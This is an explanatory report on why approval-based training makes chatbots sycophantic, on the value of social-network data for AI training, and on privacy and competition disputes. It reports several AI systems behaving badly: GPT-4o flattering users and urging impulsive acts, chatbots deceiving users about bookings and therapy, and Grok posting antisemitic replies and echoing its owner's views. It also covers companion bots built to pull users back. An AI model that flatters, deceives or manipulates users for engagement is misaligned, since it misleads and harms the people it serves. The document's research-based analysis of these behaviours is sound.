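In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically the conditions under which training on approval produces sycophancy. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a chatbot with a reward model built from people's choices.

Suppose a user says that antibiotics will cure her cold. The chatbot's possible answers either agree with her or correct her. If all the agreeing answers have one reward and all the correcting answers have another, ideal training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

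new odds = old odds × e^(s × gap)

The gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. The training strength, s, is higher when the developer sets a smaller penalty for drifting from the original model.

Suppose the chatbot agrees 20% of the time before training (odds of 0.25) and people prefer the agreeing answer 55 times in 100. The formula that links rewards to choices gives a reward gap of about 0.2. With s at 1, the odds rise to 0.31 and the chatbot agrees 23% of the time. With s at 5, it agrees 41% of the time, so a preference so slight that a developer might overlook it has doubled the rate of bad answers. If people instead preferred the correction 55 times in 100, training with s at 5 would reduce agreement to 8%.

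Because rewards usually vary within each group, agreement increases if the average of e^(s × reward) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. With gentle training, the group with the higher average reward becomes more common. With strong training, a few very high scores can determine the result. Suppose every correction scores 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −1 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 4. Agreeing answers score −0.5 on average, so gentle training (s = 0.1) cuts agreement slightly, from 20% to 19%. But strong training (s = 1) raises it from 20% to 59% because of the charming answers' high scores. A developer that tested only gentle training would have wrongly expected strong training to reduce agreement.

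Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement increased on those questions and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

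The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size. It also applies to any source of approval, so clicks, hearts and paid testers' choices would differ only in the size of the gap and the questions it affects.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the gap is larger when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. Users who give a thumbs-up are judging answers to their own questions, while paid testers may be judging answers to someone else's. Onlookers on a social network didn't ask the question either, but those who follow an account may share its owner's beliefs.

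### How much do people reward agreement?

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that people's preferences are a weaker cause of sycophancy than researchers had often assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human choices between chatbot answers. In one dataset, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points; the rest were ties. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points.

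These gaps were often largest where the user was right. But results differed between the datasets when users made mistaken moral or personal claims, such as insisting that a friend deserved an insult. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, favoured the more agreeable answer to such claims by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to represent people from several countries, the gap was −2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's visitors judge answers to their own questions, so the difference fits the conjecture about thumbs-up. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, participants and instructions, so the comparison doesn't confirm it.

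*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before training on preferences, when the models had learned only from bulk text and example answers. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and had no effect or reduced it in the other five.

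This doesn't contradict the theory, which allows preferences to push either way. But larger chatbots wrote many of the example answers, and their developers had already trained them on preferences, so some of the flattery may come indirectly from preference training. The study suggests that a sycophantic chatbot may have learned the habit from its examples. It doesn't test what users' reactions would add, because none of the three models had a training stage that rewarded likes or return visits.

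Personal information can also make a chatbot more agreeable without any change to its weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were invented, so real ones might have smaller or larger effects. A social network's owner has unusually rich material for such profiles, but any chatbot that remembers past conversations can build them too.

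Most of these measurements use language models as judges. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the usual methods and found that none measured how people perceive the behaviour. These tests might therefore rate a chatbot as sycophantic when its users find it merely polite, or miss fawning that users notice.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

The clearest case from a widely used product comes from OpenAI, which has no social network. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

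OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

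OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. Users' approval therefore helped both to train the model and to persuade the company to release it. Facebook had a similar problem when it used one measure of interaction both to rank posts and to judge proposed fixes.

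By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the model's hidden instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to give more weight to its expert testers' impressions.

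OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It hasn't published a test that removes only the thumbs-up reward, so we can't tell how much of the flattery that reward caused. The episode does show that a developer can have this problem without owning a feed or selling advertising beside it.

### Can developers train the harm out?

A developer can reward honesty and safety alongside approval. Meta's hearts experiment did this, and the rate of unsafe answers rose by less than 1.5 points. Wei and colleagues got their best results by combining guidance on honest ways to persuade, a few good examples to imitate, and a penalty for dishonest methods. Training the model to spot fabrications didn't reliably help by itself.

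Developers can also penalise sycophancy directly. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores separate qualities of an answer, so that developers can see what it rewards. The reward model had learned to favour sycophancy from another model's judgements, even though the written principles guiding those judgements discouraged it. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy made the trained model's ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

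Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. In the antibiotics example, it is 0.2 for each agreeing answer, which cancels the gap, so the chatbot still agrees 20% of the time after training. But to apply the penalty, the developer has to detect agreement. Suppose its detector catches blunt agreement but misses tactful agreement, and each kind makes up half of the agreeing answers before training. With s at 5, total agreement rises from 20% to 32%, but detected agreement falls from 10% to 8.5%, so the developer would measure an improvement even though the chatbot had become more sycophantic.

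Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they had another model remove harmful conversations from the booking chatbot's training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, mixing in general safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on standard tests.

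These results suggest that extra rewards work well against harms a developer can recognise in its training conversations. General safety data works less well, because it may not include the situation in which the model has learned to misbehave.

### Would rewarding loyalty punish flattery?

Users may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up but later leave because of the flattery. If so, a developer could reduce flattery by rewarding long-term retention. The experiment on decision tasks gives this idea some support, since people liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot less. The picture-sharing network Pinterest has also used longer-term rewards in practice. Its recommender takes account of what people do later, and *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that this improved both engagement and retention.

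With a chatbot, it is hard to tell which reply made someone stay. If a user reads 200 replies in a month and then renews her subscription, a simple reward for renewal gives equal credit to all 200, including any that misled her. A developer with enough users could find patterns, but the signal would be much weaker than a thumbs-up on a single reply.

People can also stay loyal to something that is bad for them, so retention targets would discourage flattery that users come to dislike but not flattery that makes them dependent. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these targets reward continued use even when a person would be better off using the chatbot less. They would prefer developers to offer an optional mode trained and judged on outcomes such as less regret and progress towards the user's own goals. Those outcomes are much harder to measure than renewals.

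### Do tasks with checkable answers help?

Developers now do much of their training on checkable tasks such as mathematics and code, where a pleasing style earns no reward. Approval should have less influence as these tasks supply more of the total reward. According to OpenAI, the opposite happened in the April update, when added reward signals weakened the one that had kept flattery down.

Measurements from open models give this argument little support. One model that Yang and colleagues studied, OLMo 3, was trained on preferences and then, in a final stage, on checkable tasks. During that final stage, its sycophancy rose by 11.7 points on a test of whether it echoed users' opinions, rose by 4.1 points on a second test, and fell by about one point on a third. Another model, Tülu 3, barely changed in a similar stage. OLMo 3's large rise suggests that training on checkable tasks doesn't reliably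 remove sycophancy, though a single such rise doesn't show that the training causes it.

One reason may be that a model can learn different habits for different situations. The therapy chatbot that misled 2% of its users gave the other 98% sound advice. A model could likewise be strict when it reviews code but indulgent when someone asks about their marriage.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether engagement rewards do more damage than ordinary ratings, a developer would need to train three copies of one model on the same questions for the same length of time, one using paid testers' choices, one using users' thumbs-up, and one using onlookers' likes on public replies. People who didn't know which copy wrote each answer could then check the answers for honesty and safety. No published experiment appears to have done this.

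Meta's hearts experiment came closest to testing this, because it used real users and compared versions with and without the extra reward. But the hearts supplemented the testers' ratings instead of replacing them, and the experiment's results don't include a measure of honesty. El and Zou didn't compare their models with a version trained on ordinary ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared several sources of human choices but didn't train models on them.

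Meta or xAI could collect the onlookers' likes on its own service, while a standalone developer would need a social network's cooperation.

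## What is a social network's data worth for training, and can its owner shut rivals out?

A social network can give an AI developer past posts to train on, live posts to look up, and records of how people reacted. SpaceX calls X a "data engine", a term that covers all three, but a rival can replace some much more easily than others.

| Data | Main use | What the owner has | What a rival can do |
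| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past posts | Training text | The full archive, with account records that help to spot spam | Buy a licence, use old public collections, or copy posts at some legal risk |
| Live posts | Material to look up when answering | Every post within seconds | Search news sites and other networks, usually a little later |
| Behaviour | Rewards and user profiles | Who saw, skipped, liked or lingered over each post | See public totals, and record reactions to its own chatbot |

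X's archive is large, but not by the standards of AI training. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports a median length of about 30 tokens for the collection of posts it studied. Social Media Today's figures for 2023 imply that two fifths of X's posts were originals or replies. If that share still holds for today's 350 million posts a day, people add roughly 4 billion tokens of new text daily, or 1.5 trillion a year. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so a year of new text from X, spam included, would come to a tenth of that.

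Old posts are also hard to keep exclusive. Xing and colleagues got their posts, with like and repost counts, from a public collection covering 2021 to 2023.

Live posts lose their value quickly. Suppose a bridge closes at 8:05, a resident posts about it on X at 8:06, and the local newspaper reports it at 8:30. A chatbot that reads X can warn a driver 24 minutes before one that relies on news sites, but by nine o'clock both can give the warning. Reading live posts also exposes the chatbot to more false reports, which gives its developer a reason to train the model to distinguish eyewitness accounts from rumours.

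Records of behaviour are the hardest data to replace, but not necessarily the most useful. Anyone can see how many likes a post on X has. The owner can also see whether those likes came from people who usually agree with the author, and it can test different replies on randomly chosen users. But most posts offer little to learn from. In the 2021–2023 collection, 43% of posts had no likes, reposts, replies or quotes, and fewer than 3% had more than 500. The earlier experiments with hearts and thumbs-up also suggest that reactions are a better guide to tone than to accuracy.

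### Do popular posts make good training text?

SpaceX presents X's data to investors as an advantage for Grok, and Meta plans for Muse Spark, the model behind its chatbot, to draw on what people share on its networks. Neither is evidence that training on posts improves a model.

Xing and colleagues tested this on four small open models that were already trained. They continued training the models on bulk text made up only of Twitter posts. One set contained short, popular posts, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 reactions. The comparison set contained posts of more than 100 tokens with no reactions. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, and each model went through its set three times. The researchers then trained every model, including the originals, to follow instructions, using 5,000 example answers.

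They later repeated the test on one model, Llama 3 8B, with randomly chosen posts and with C4, a widely used collection of web pages. These are that model's scores:

| Further training on | School science questions | Finding information in long texts | Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
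| Long posts with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

All the further training harmed the model somewhat, and training on the popular posts harmed it most. After training on the popular posts, the model gave no reasoning for about three quarters of the science questions it got wrong, only an answer.

The random posts are the best guide to what an owner would get from an unfiltered archive. They hurt the model's performance on the science questions no more than ordinary web pages did, but they hurt its performance on long texts much more and made it more likely to help with harmful requests. Selecting short, popular posts caused the extra loss in reasoning. A network's owner might be tempted to select posts by popularity, since it already counts likes.

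Xing and colleagues also tested popularity and length separately. Choosing popular posts instead of posts with no reactions lowered the score on the science questions by 16.6 points, and choosing short posts instead of long ones lowered it by 10. Length mattered more for safety, where choosing short posts raised the risk score by 28.6 points and choosing popular ones raised it by 6.4. An owner could therefore avoid much of the harm by training only on long posts, but posts of more than 100 tokens supplied only 4% of the collection's text. On the earlier estimate, that share would be about 60 billion tokens a year from X.

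Another version of the experiment sorted posts by content. GPT-4o-mini marked clickbait, conspiracy theories and other superficial posts as junk, and agreed with human judges 76% of the time. Llama scored 67.7 on the science questions after training on the junk posts, and 76.6 after training on the better ones. The loss disappeared when better posts made up just a fifth of the mixture. But the risk score was about 84 for both sets, so filtering by content did little for safety.

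### How far do these results apply to frontier models?

The damage varied a lot between models. Llama scored 15 points lower on the science questions when trained on the popular posts than when trained on the long ones, while Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B scored only about 4 points lower. The most striking result was that Llama's score for psychopathy on a personality test rose from 2.2 to 75.7, but Qwen2.5 7B's rose only from 0.5 to 1.1.

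The larger Llama 3 70B also did worse, losing 5 points on the harder science questions when it answered directly, compared with 6 for the 8B version. The researchers compared the larger model only with its original version, so some of its loss may have come from further training in general, as some of the smaller model's loss did.

The harm was also hard to undo. After further training on 50,000 example answers, the damaged Llama still scored 17 points below the original on the science questions. Making smaller adjustments to the model during the training on posts prevented most of the damage. With adjustments a tenth of the usual size, the score on long texts was 87.6 instead of 71.0, although the model also learned less from the posts.

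A frontier developer would probably mix posts with far more text from other sources, then do much more post-training than these researchers did. Mixing helped even in this experiment. When popular posts made up a fifth of the training text and long posts the rest, Llama scored 71.2 on the science questions, only about a point below its score with no popular posts. The safety scores are also a weak guide to commercial models, because Llama's risk score was already 61.4 before training on any posts. The experiment is good evidence against using likes to choose training text, but it doesn't show that training on X made Grok worse.

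### What happens when machines write the posts?

Training on AI-written posts can make a model's writing more uniform. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that rare content gradually disappeared. Suppose one post in a hundred contains a regional word, and a model is trained on a hundred posts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. If none does, neither that model nor any trained only on its output will use it. The chance is the same for a model trained on a million posts and a word that appears in one post in a million.

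The danger of model collapse is much smaller if the developer keeps the human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models didn't collapse when the researchers added AI-written text to the original data instead of replacing it. X and Meta have many years of posts from before chatbots became common, and so do some of their rivals.

New posts are harder to sort into human and AI writing, but the network's owner can do it better than a rival. It knows which posts its own chatbot wrote, and it can see how fast a user types and whether hundreds of accounts share a connection. Suppose half of 1,000 new posts are by AI, and neither company removes any human posts by mistake. If the owner catches 90% of the AI posts, 50 of the remaining 550 posts are by AI, or 9%. If a rival that sees only the text catches 60%, 200 of its remaining 700 are by AI, or 29%.

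That advantage matters only if the owner uses it. SpaceX's count of daily posts may include posts written by AI, so the count could rise even if people wrote less. An owner that promotes its chatbot's replies in the feed also makes its future training data harder to clean.

### When do more users stop helping?

Data-enabled learning is economists' term for improving a product with data from its customers. *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, analyses how it affects competition. The paper distinguishes between learning across users, where one person's data improves the product for everyone, and learning within a user, where it improves the product only for that person. A chatbot learns across users if some of them correct its spelling of a new band's name and it then spells the name correctly for everyone. It learns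 within a user if it remembers that one woman is a vegetarian. She would have to tell a rival chatbot again, which gives her a reason to stay.

The size of this advantage depends on how soon the learning levels off. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of its users prefer short answers. A survey with 10,000 replies has a margin of error of about one percentage point. A million replies would reduce that to about a tenth of a point, but the extra precision probably wouldn't change what the developer does. In a 2020 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Hagiu and Wright gave the example of smart thermostats, which need only a few days to learn what temperatures people like, so a new manufacturer can soon catch up.

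Adding users keeps helping when a product has to handle rare or new situations. If one user in 100,000 asks about a certain rare disease, a chatbot with a million users gets ten such questions and one with 100 million gets a thousand. The value of new posts about the news doesn't level off either, because older posts don't cover the latest events.

This suggests that reactions on a social network add little to what the network's owner can learn about tone from its own chatbot's users. OpenAI, with more than a billion weekly users, would lose little if X refused to share its likes. A new developer with 50,000 users would lose more, so withholding the data may hold back small rivals more than leading ones.

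### Reddit sells, X refuses

Licences sold by Reddit, which owns no frontier model, give some idea of what a network's posts are worth. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year to train on its posts, and Reddit's prospectus put the total value of its data licences at $203 million over two to three years. Google's $60 million is about 2% of what SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, earned in 2023. Reddit's long discussions may be better training text than most posts on X.

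In June 2025, about ten weeks after its merger with xAI, X changed its developer agreement to forbid outsiders from using its posts to train or fine-tune a frontier model. It still sells data for other purposes, so the ban mainly affects the customers most likely to compete with Grok.

This is what foreclosure would look like, which means denying rivals an input or a route to customers that they need to compete. But there are other possible explanations. A seller has to forbid free use before anyone will pay, and Reddit, for example, has sued Anthropic over alleged copying of its posts. X could also be holding out for a better price. And Musk objected to Microsoft's use of Twitter's data in 2023, two years before the merger.

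A ban on training may not stop rivals from using a network's data. YouTube's rules forbid other developers from training on its videos, but the *New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of them.

### Why refusing to sell might not pay

Economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that the owner of a vital input usually gains nothing by refusing to sell it. Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) is the best-known statement of this view. Suppose people would pay $20 a month for a chatbot that knows the latest posts and nothing for one that doesn't. Running the chatbot costs the network $12 a month per customer and a rival $9. If the network refuses to sell its data, it makes $8 per customer. If it charges the rival $10 per customer for the data, it makes $10 and the rival still makes $1. The network makes more by selling because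 the fee captures most of the savings from the rival's lower costs.

ChatGPT would remain useful without X's posts, contrary to the argument's assumption that no chatbot can compete without the data. If X's owner refused to license the posts, ChatGPT would be only a little worse, and the owner has to compare the fees it would give up with the profit from customers who would switch to its own chatbot.

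Suppose a million people would leave rival chatbots if those chatbots lost access to a network's posts, and each of these users is worth $200 a year in profit to the rivals. The rivals would pay up to $200 million a year for access, and the network could charge, say, $180 million. If the network refuses to sell access, 30% of those who leave switch to its own chatbot, and the rest choose something else or stop using chatbots.

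| Case | Profit from selling | Profit from refusing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A customer is worth $200 to everyone | $180 million | 300,000 × $200 = $60 million |
| A customer is worth $700 to the network | $180 million | 300,000 × $700 = $210 million |
| The network can collect only $50 million in fees | $50 million | $60 million |

In the first case, refusing to license the data to rivals costs the network $120 million a year. In the second, refusing is profitable because each new customer also brings advertising income to the feed. That income would have to be large, since refusing is profitable only if a customer is worth more than $600 to the network. In the third case, rivals pay less than the data is worth to them, perhaps because they can copy much of it or because a model keeps what it has learned after the licence expires.

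On these numbers, foreclosure looks less attractive for X than for Google. ChatGPT has far more users than Grok, so someone who leaves another chatbot because its news is stale may be more likely to switch to ChatGPT or Gemini than to Grok. Good substitutes for the data would lower the figures in both columns, because fewer people would leave and rivals would pay less to keep them.

### How ownership can make refusal pay

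A network that sells its data to several rivals may find it hard to charge much. Hart and Tirole analysed this problem in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (1990). Suppose the data is worth $100 million to a developer that has it exclusively, but only $30 million each to two developers that both have it, because competition forces them to pass most of the benefit on to users. The network would like to sell to one developer for $100 million. But after that sale, it could earn another $30 million by selling to the second. The first developer expects this and offers only $30 million, so the network earns $60 million in all.

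If the network buys a developer and refuses to give its data to anyone else, it keeps the whole $100 million. An enforceable exclusive contract would have the same effect, so ownership matters most where such a contract is hard to write or enforce. Either way, users benefit less from competition.

An owner may also refuse to license its data to protect its network. A chatbot company that grows large enough might start its own feed, as OpenAI tried with Sora. An owner that fears this might give up licence fees now to keep a future competitor small. A calculation of one year's profits would leave out that longer-term benefit.

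Keeping the data exclusive strengthens the incentive to train on it, since skills that rivals can copy give a developer less of an advantage. Owning the data also strengthens that incentive. A standalone developer will pay $60 million for posts only if it expects at least that much benefit. The owner can use its posts without paying and still sell copies, so it may train on text that nobody would buy. The brain-rot experiment gives the owner a reason to check first whether the posts help.

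### Europe's limits on training with users' posts

Even a company that owns a social network needs a legal basis under the European Union's data protection law to train on personal data in what people post there. Meta and X have relied on "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without asking for consent if its reasons for doing so outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Those people have a right to object. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the main regulator for both companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

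The commission took X to court in August 2024 over its use of Europeans' posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May and August that year. In April 2025, the commission opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. It doesn't appear to have announced a decision.

A newer dispute concerns Grok Bot, X's AI agent. X had trained models on information the agent gathered about people other than its users, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which cites Politico. For example, if a user lets an agent read her messages, it may also collect what her friends wrote, even though they never agreed to that. The Irish regulator called the practice a serious concern and asked X to stop, and X confirmed in November 2026 that it had. Gerke reported in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen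 Grok-Training* that the halt is provisional.

Other developers face similar questions. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), the Data Protection Commission said it had recently been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents and related model training. An agent can gather personal data without a social network, so these limits may come to affect standalone developers as much as X.

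Meta got further with European posts than X did. It paused its plans in June 2024 at the Irish commission's request, then began training in May 2025 on adults' public posts and comments and on people's conversations with Meta AI. Users can object, and Meta said it would leave out private messages. A court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training a few days before it began. The court was ruling on an urgent request, so its decision did not settle the law for good.

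Regulators often influence such plans without issuing a formal decision. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes five years of this kind of supervision, and covers companies' legal basis for using data, the right to object and the protection of children.

Privacy law can also give an owner a respectable reason to refuse rivals. A network may be able to justify training its own model on users' posts but struggle to justify giving their viewing histories to another company. A rule against such sharing protects users, but it also preserves the owner's advantage, whether or not the owner wanted to shut rivals out.

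### X's attempt to end its American privacy order

In the United States, X trains Grok by default on users' public posts and their conversations with Grok. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order is one of the few binding American checks on how X handles user data. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, imposed the order and a $150 million penalty in May 2022 because Twitter, as X was then called, had used phone numbers and email addresses that people gave for account security to target advertisements.

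X has asked the FTC to end the order at the close of 2026, 16 years early, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). X argues that the staff responsible have left, that compliance costs millions of dollars, and that ending the order would protect free speech and is critical to American leadership in AI. X also asked a court to end the order in 2023, and the Justice Department called that request meritless.

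The argument about AI is the weakest of these, because X has been able to train Grok on American posts while the order was in force. The order may still slow the company down or make some uses of data more expensive. Ending it would remove a form of outside supervision just as the data became more valuable for training. The petition was still pending in June 2026, and the FTC was due to vote after public comments closed on 2 July.

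### The European case over YouTube

The European Commission's investigation of Google is the closest thing to a legal test of whether an AI developer that owns a platform can shut rivals out. The Commission opened it in December 2025 to examine Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI. According to the Commission's announcement, as the Dutch website 1848 reproduced it, people who upload videos to YouTube must let Google use them for purposes that include training generative AI, and Google doesn't pay them for this. YouTube also bars rival developers from training on the same videos.

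The case therefore combines the complaint that Google takes too much from creators with the complaint that it gives too little to rivals. DW reported that investigators would ask whether Google pays creators fairly for videos it uses in training. A remedy for one complaint could make the other worse. If the Commission simply opened YouTube to every developer, more companies would train on creators' work without paying them. If it let creators refuse, both Google and its rivals might have less to train on. Letting creators license their videos to any developer would address both complaints, though each creator would have little power to bargain alone.

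Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever", according to Fortune (2025). Competition between chatbots is intense, but that doesn't resolve the question about YouTube, because one company in a market with several strong competitors can still have an input that the others lack.

The investigation was still open at the end of October 2026, when five French publishers' groups added their own complaint (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. It has no legal deadline for a decision (European Interest, *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct*). Recent activity has centred on search. In September, for example, the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's new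 way to opt out of its AI features (The News International, 2026, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*).

In July 2026, the EU ordered Google to give rivals access to search data and to open its Android phone software to their AI services (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026). The order doesn't cover YouTube's videos, but it shows that a regulator can require a company to share data it would prefer to keep.

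American courts have been less receptive to complaints about Google's use of other people's content. In 2026 a federal judge dismissed three competition lawsuits from publishers and an education company over Google's unpaid use of their material for AI. Singh (2026) argues in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* that the judge rejected those theories but left others open. She wants the government to argue that Google has monopsony power, meaning it is such a dominant buyer of publishers' content that it can set the terms. The same argument might apply to YouTube creators if they have no comparable place to post their videos.

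## What happened at xAI after it joined with X?

Within a year of buying X in March 2025, xAI had apologised for a chatbot that publicly praised Hitler, and several governments were investigating it over sexualised images of real people. Company statements, published instructions and leaked documents establish part of what happened. Much of the rest comes from former employees, most of them unnamed. Outsiders can only infer the motives.

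### Grok's antisemitic posts

Anyone on X can tag @grok under a post, and the chatbot replies in public. At about 11 pm in California on 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code behind these replies. The next day Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update ran for 16 hours before xAI switched the replies off.

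xAI explained that the update had brought back old instructions it no longer used. Its staff ran ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes, and traced the behaviour to three lines:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending "politically correct" people.
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response".
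- Grok should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", and not repeat what the post already contained.

The company concluded that Grok had ignored its core values to make replies engaging, and had reinforced whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. If someone tagged Grok under a bigoted post, the second line required it to match that tone. Its reply then became part of the thread and could influence the next reply.

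Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", PolitiFact reported. That explains some of the posts, but Engadget noted that others contained unprompted Nazi references. The old instructions also told Grok to be "maximally based", slang that the far right uses for defying "woke" views, according to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025).

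xAI itself said that it once told Grok to be engaging on X, and that this contributed to the harm. The company blamed the instructions and fixed the problem by removing them. But none of the three lines mentions Hitler, so something in the model's training must also have left it capable of such replies. xAI didn't explain the role of training, and outsiders can't repeat its ablations.

### Looking up the owner's opinion

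That same week, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. Willison (*Grok*, 2025) asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

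Several people reproduced the behaviour. In one test that Gizmodo described, Grok drew on 29 of Musk's posts, though the tester didn't see it do this on less sensitive topics.

Techdirt called this deliberate deception. Willison thought it was probably unintended, because Grok readily revealed its hidden instructions and they didn't mention Musk. xAI later gave much the same explanation, saying that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis.

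Owning X made it easier for Grok to look up Musk's views because it could search his posts directly, though a standalone developer's chatbot could also find its chief executive's views on the web. Grok's searches also picked up its own recent history. When people asked for its surname, it found a viral joke about "MechaHitler" and repeated the name. The July posts influenced Grok's answers within days, without further training.

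There is better evidence that Musk deliberately tried to influence Grok's politics. In early July, after he had complained about its answers, xAI told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Days after the antisemitic posts, a user objected that Grok still accepted, among other things, that human activity drives climate change. Musk replied that he was trying to make Grok less left-wing but that it tipped too easily into "mechahitler", according to Techdirt. This evidence comes from Musk's own description of his efforts rather than from anonymous sources, but it doesn't show whether he was changing Grok's instructions or its training.

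### "User active seconds" and the companions

Two unnamed people told the Washington Post that after leaving his government job in May 2025, Musk spent much of his time at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there. They said he repeatedly promoted a new engagement metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. For the Post's February 2026 investigation, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees and obtained internal documents. Musk and xAI did not respond to their questions.

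If "active seconds" measures what its name suggests, bad answers can raise it as readily as good ones. A user who spends 20 minutes getting Grok to fix a spreadsheet adds 1,200 seconds, while one who gets the right answer in a minute adds 60. No published evidence shows that xAI used the metric as a reward signal, but staff who know that the owner watches a number can still change what they build to raise it.

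In July 2025 xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. The Post's reporters obtained the instructions for Ani and other companions from the code of Grok's website and verified them. Ani's instructions were to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "undivided adoration". Another companion's were to "toss in a fun question or a random story" if the conversation stalled.

Musk personally supervised Ani's creation, and xAI required female employees to provide their faces and voices to train it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025). Tests by the child-safety group Common Sense Media, published in *Grok and @grok on X*, found that companions sent notifications inviting people back. Users could unlock clothing for a companion by maintaining a "streak" and raise their relationship level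 by spending more time with it.

Three people told the Post that xAI had originally advised workers on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. Two said this had changed by the summer of 2025. One worker said it had become acceptable to label AI-generated nude images. Another said the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence.

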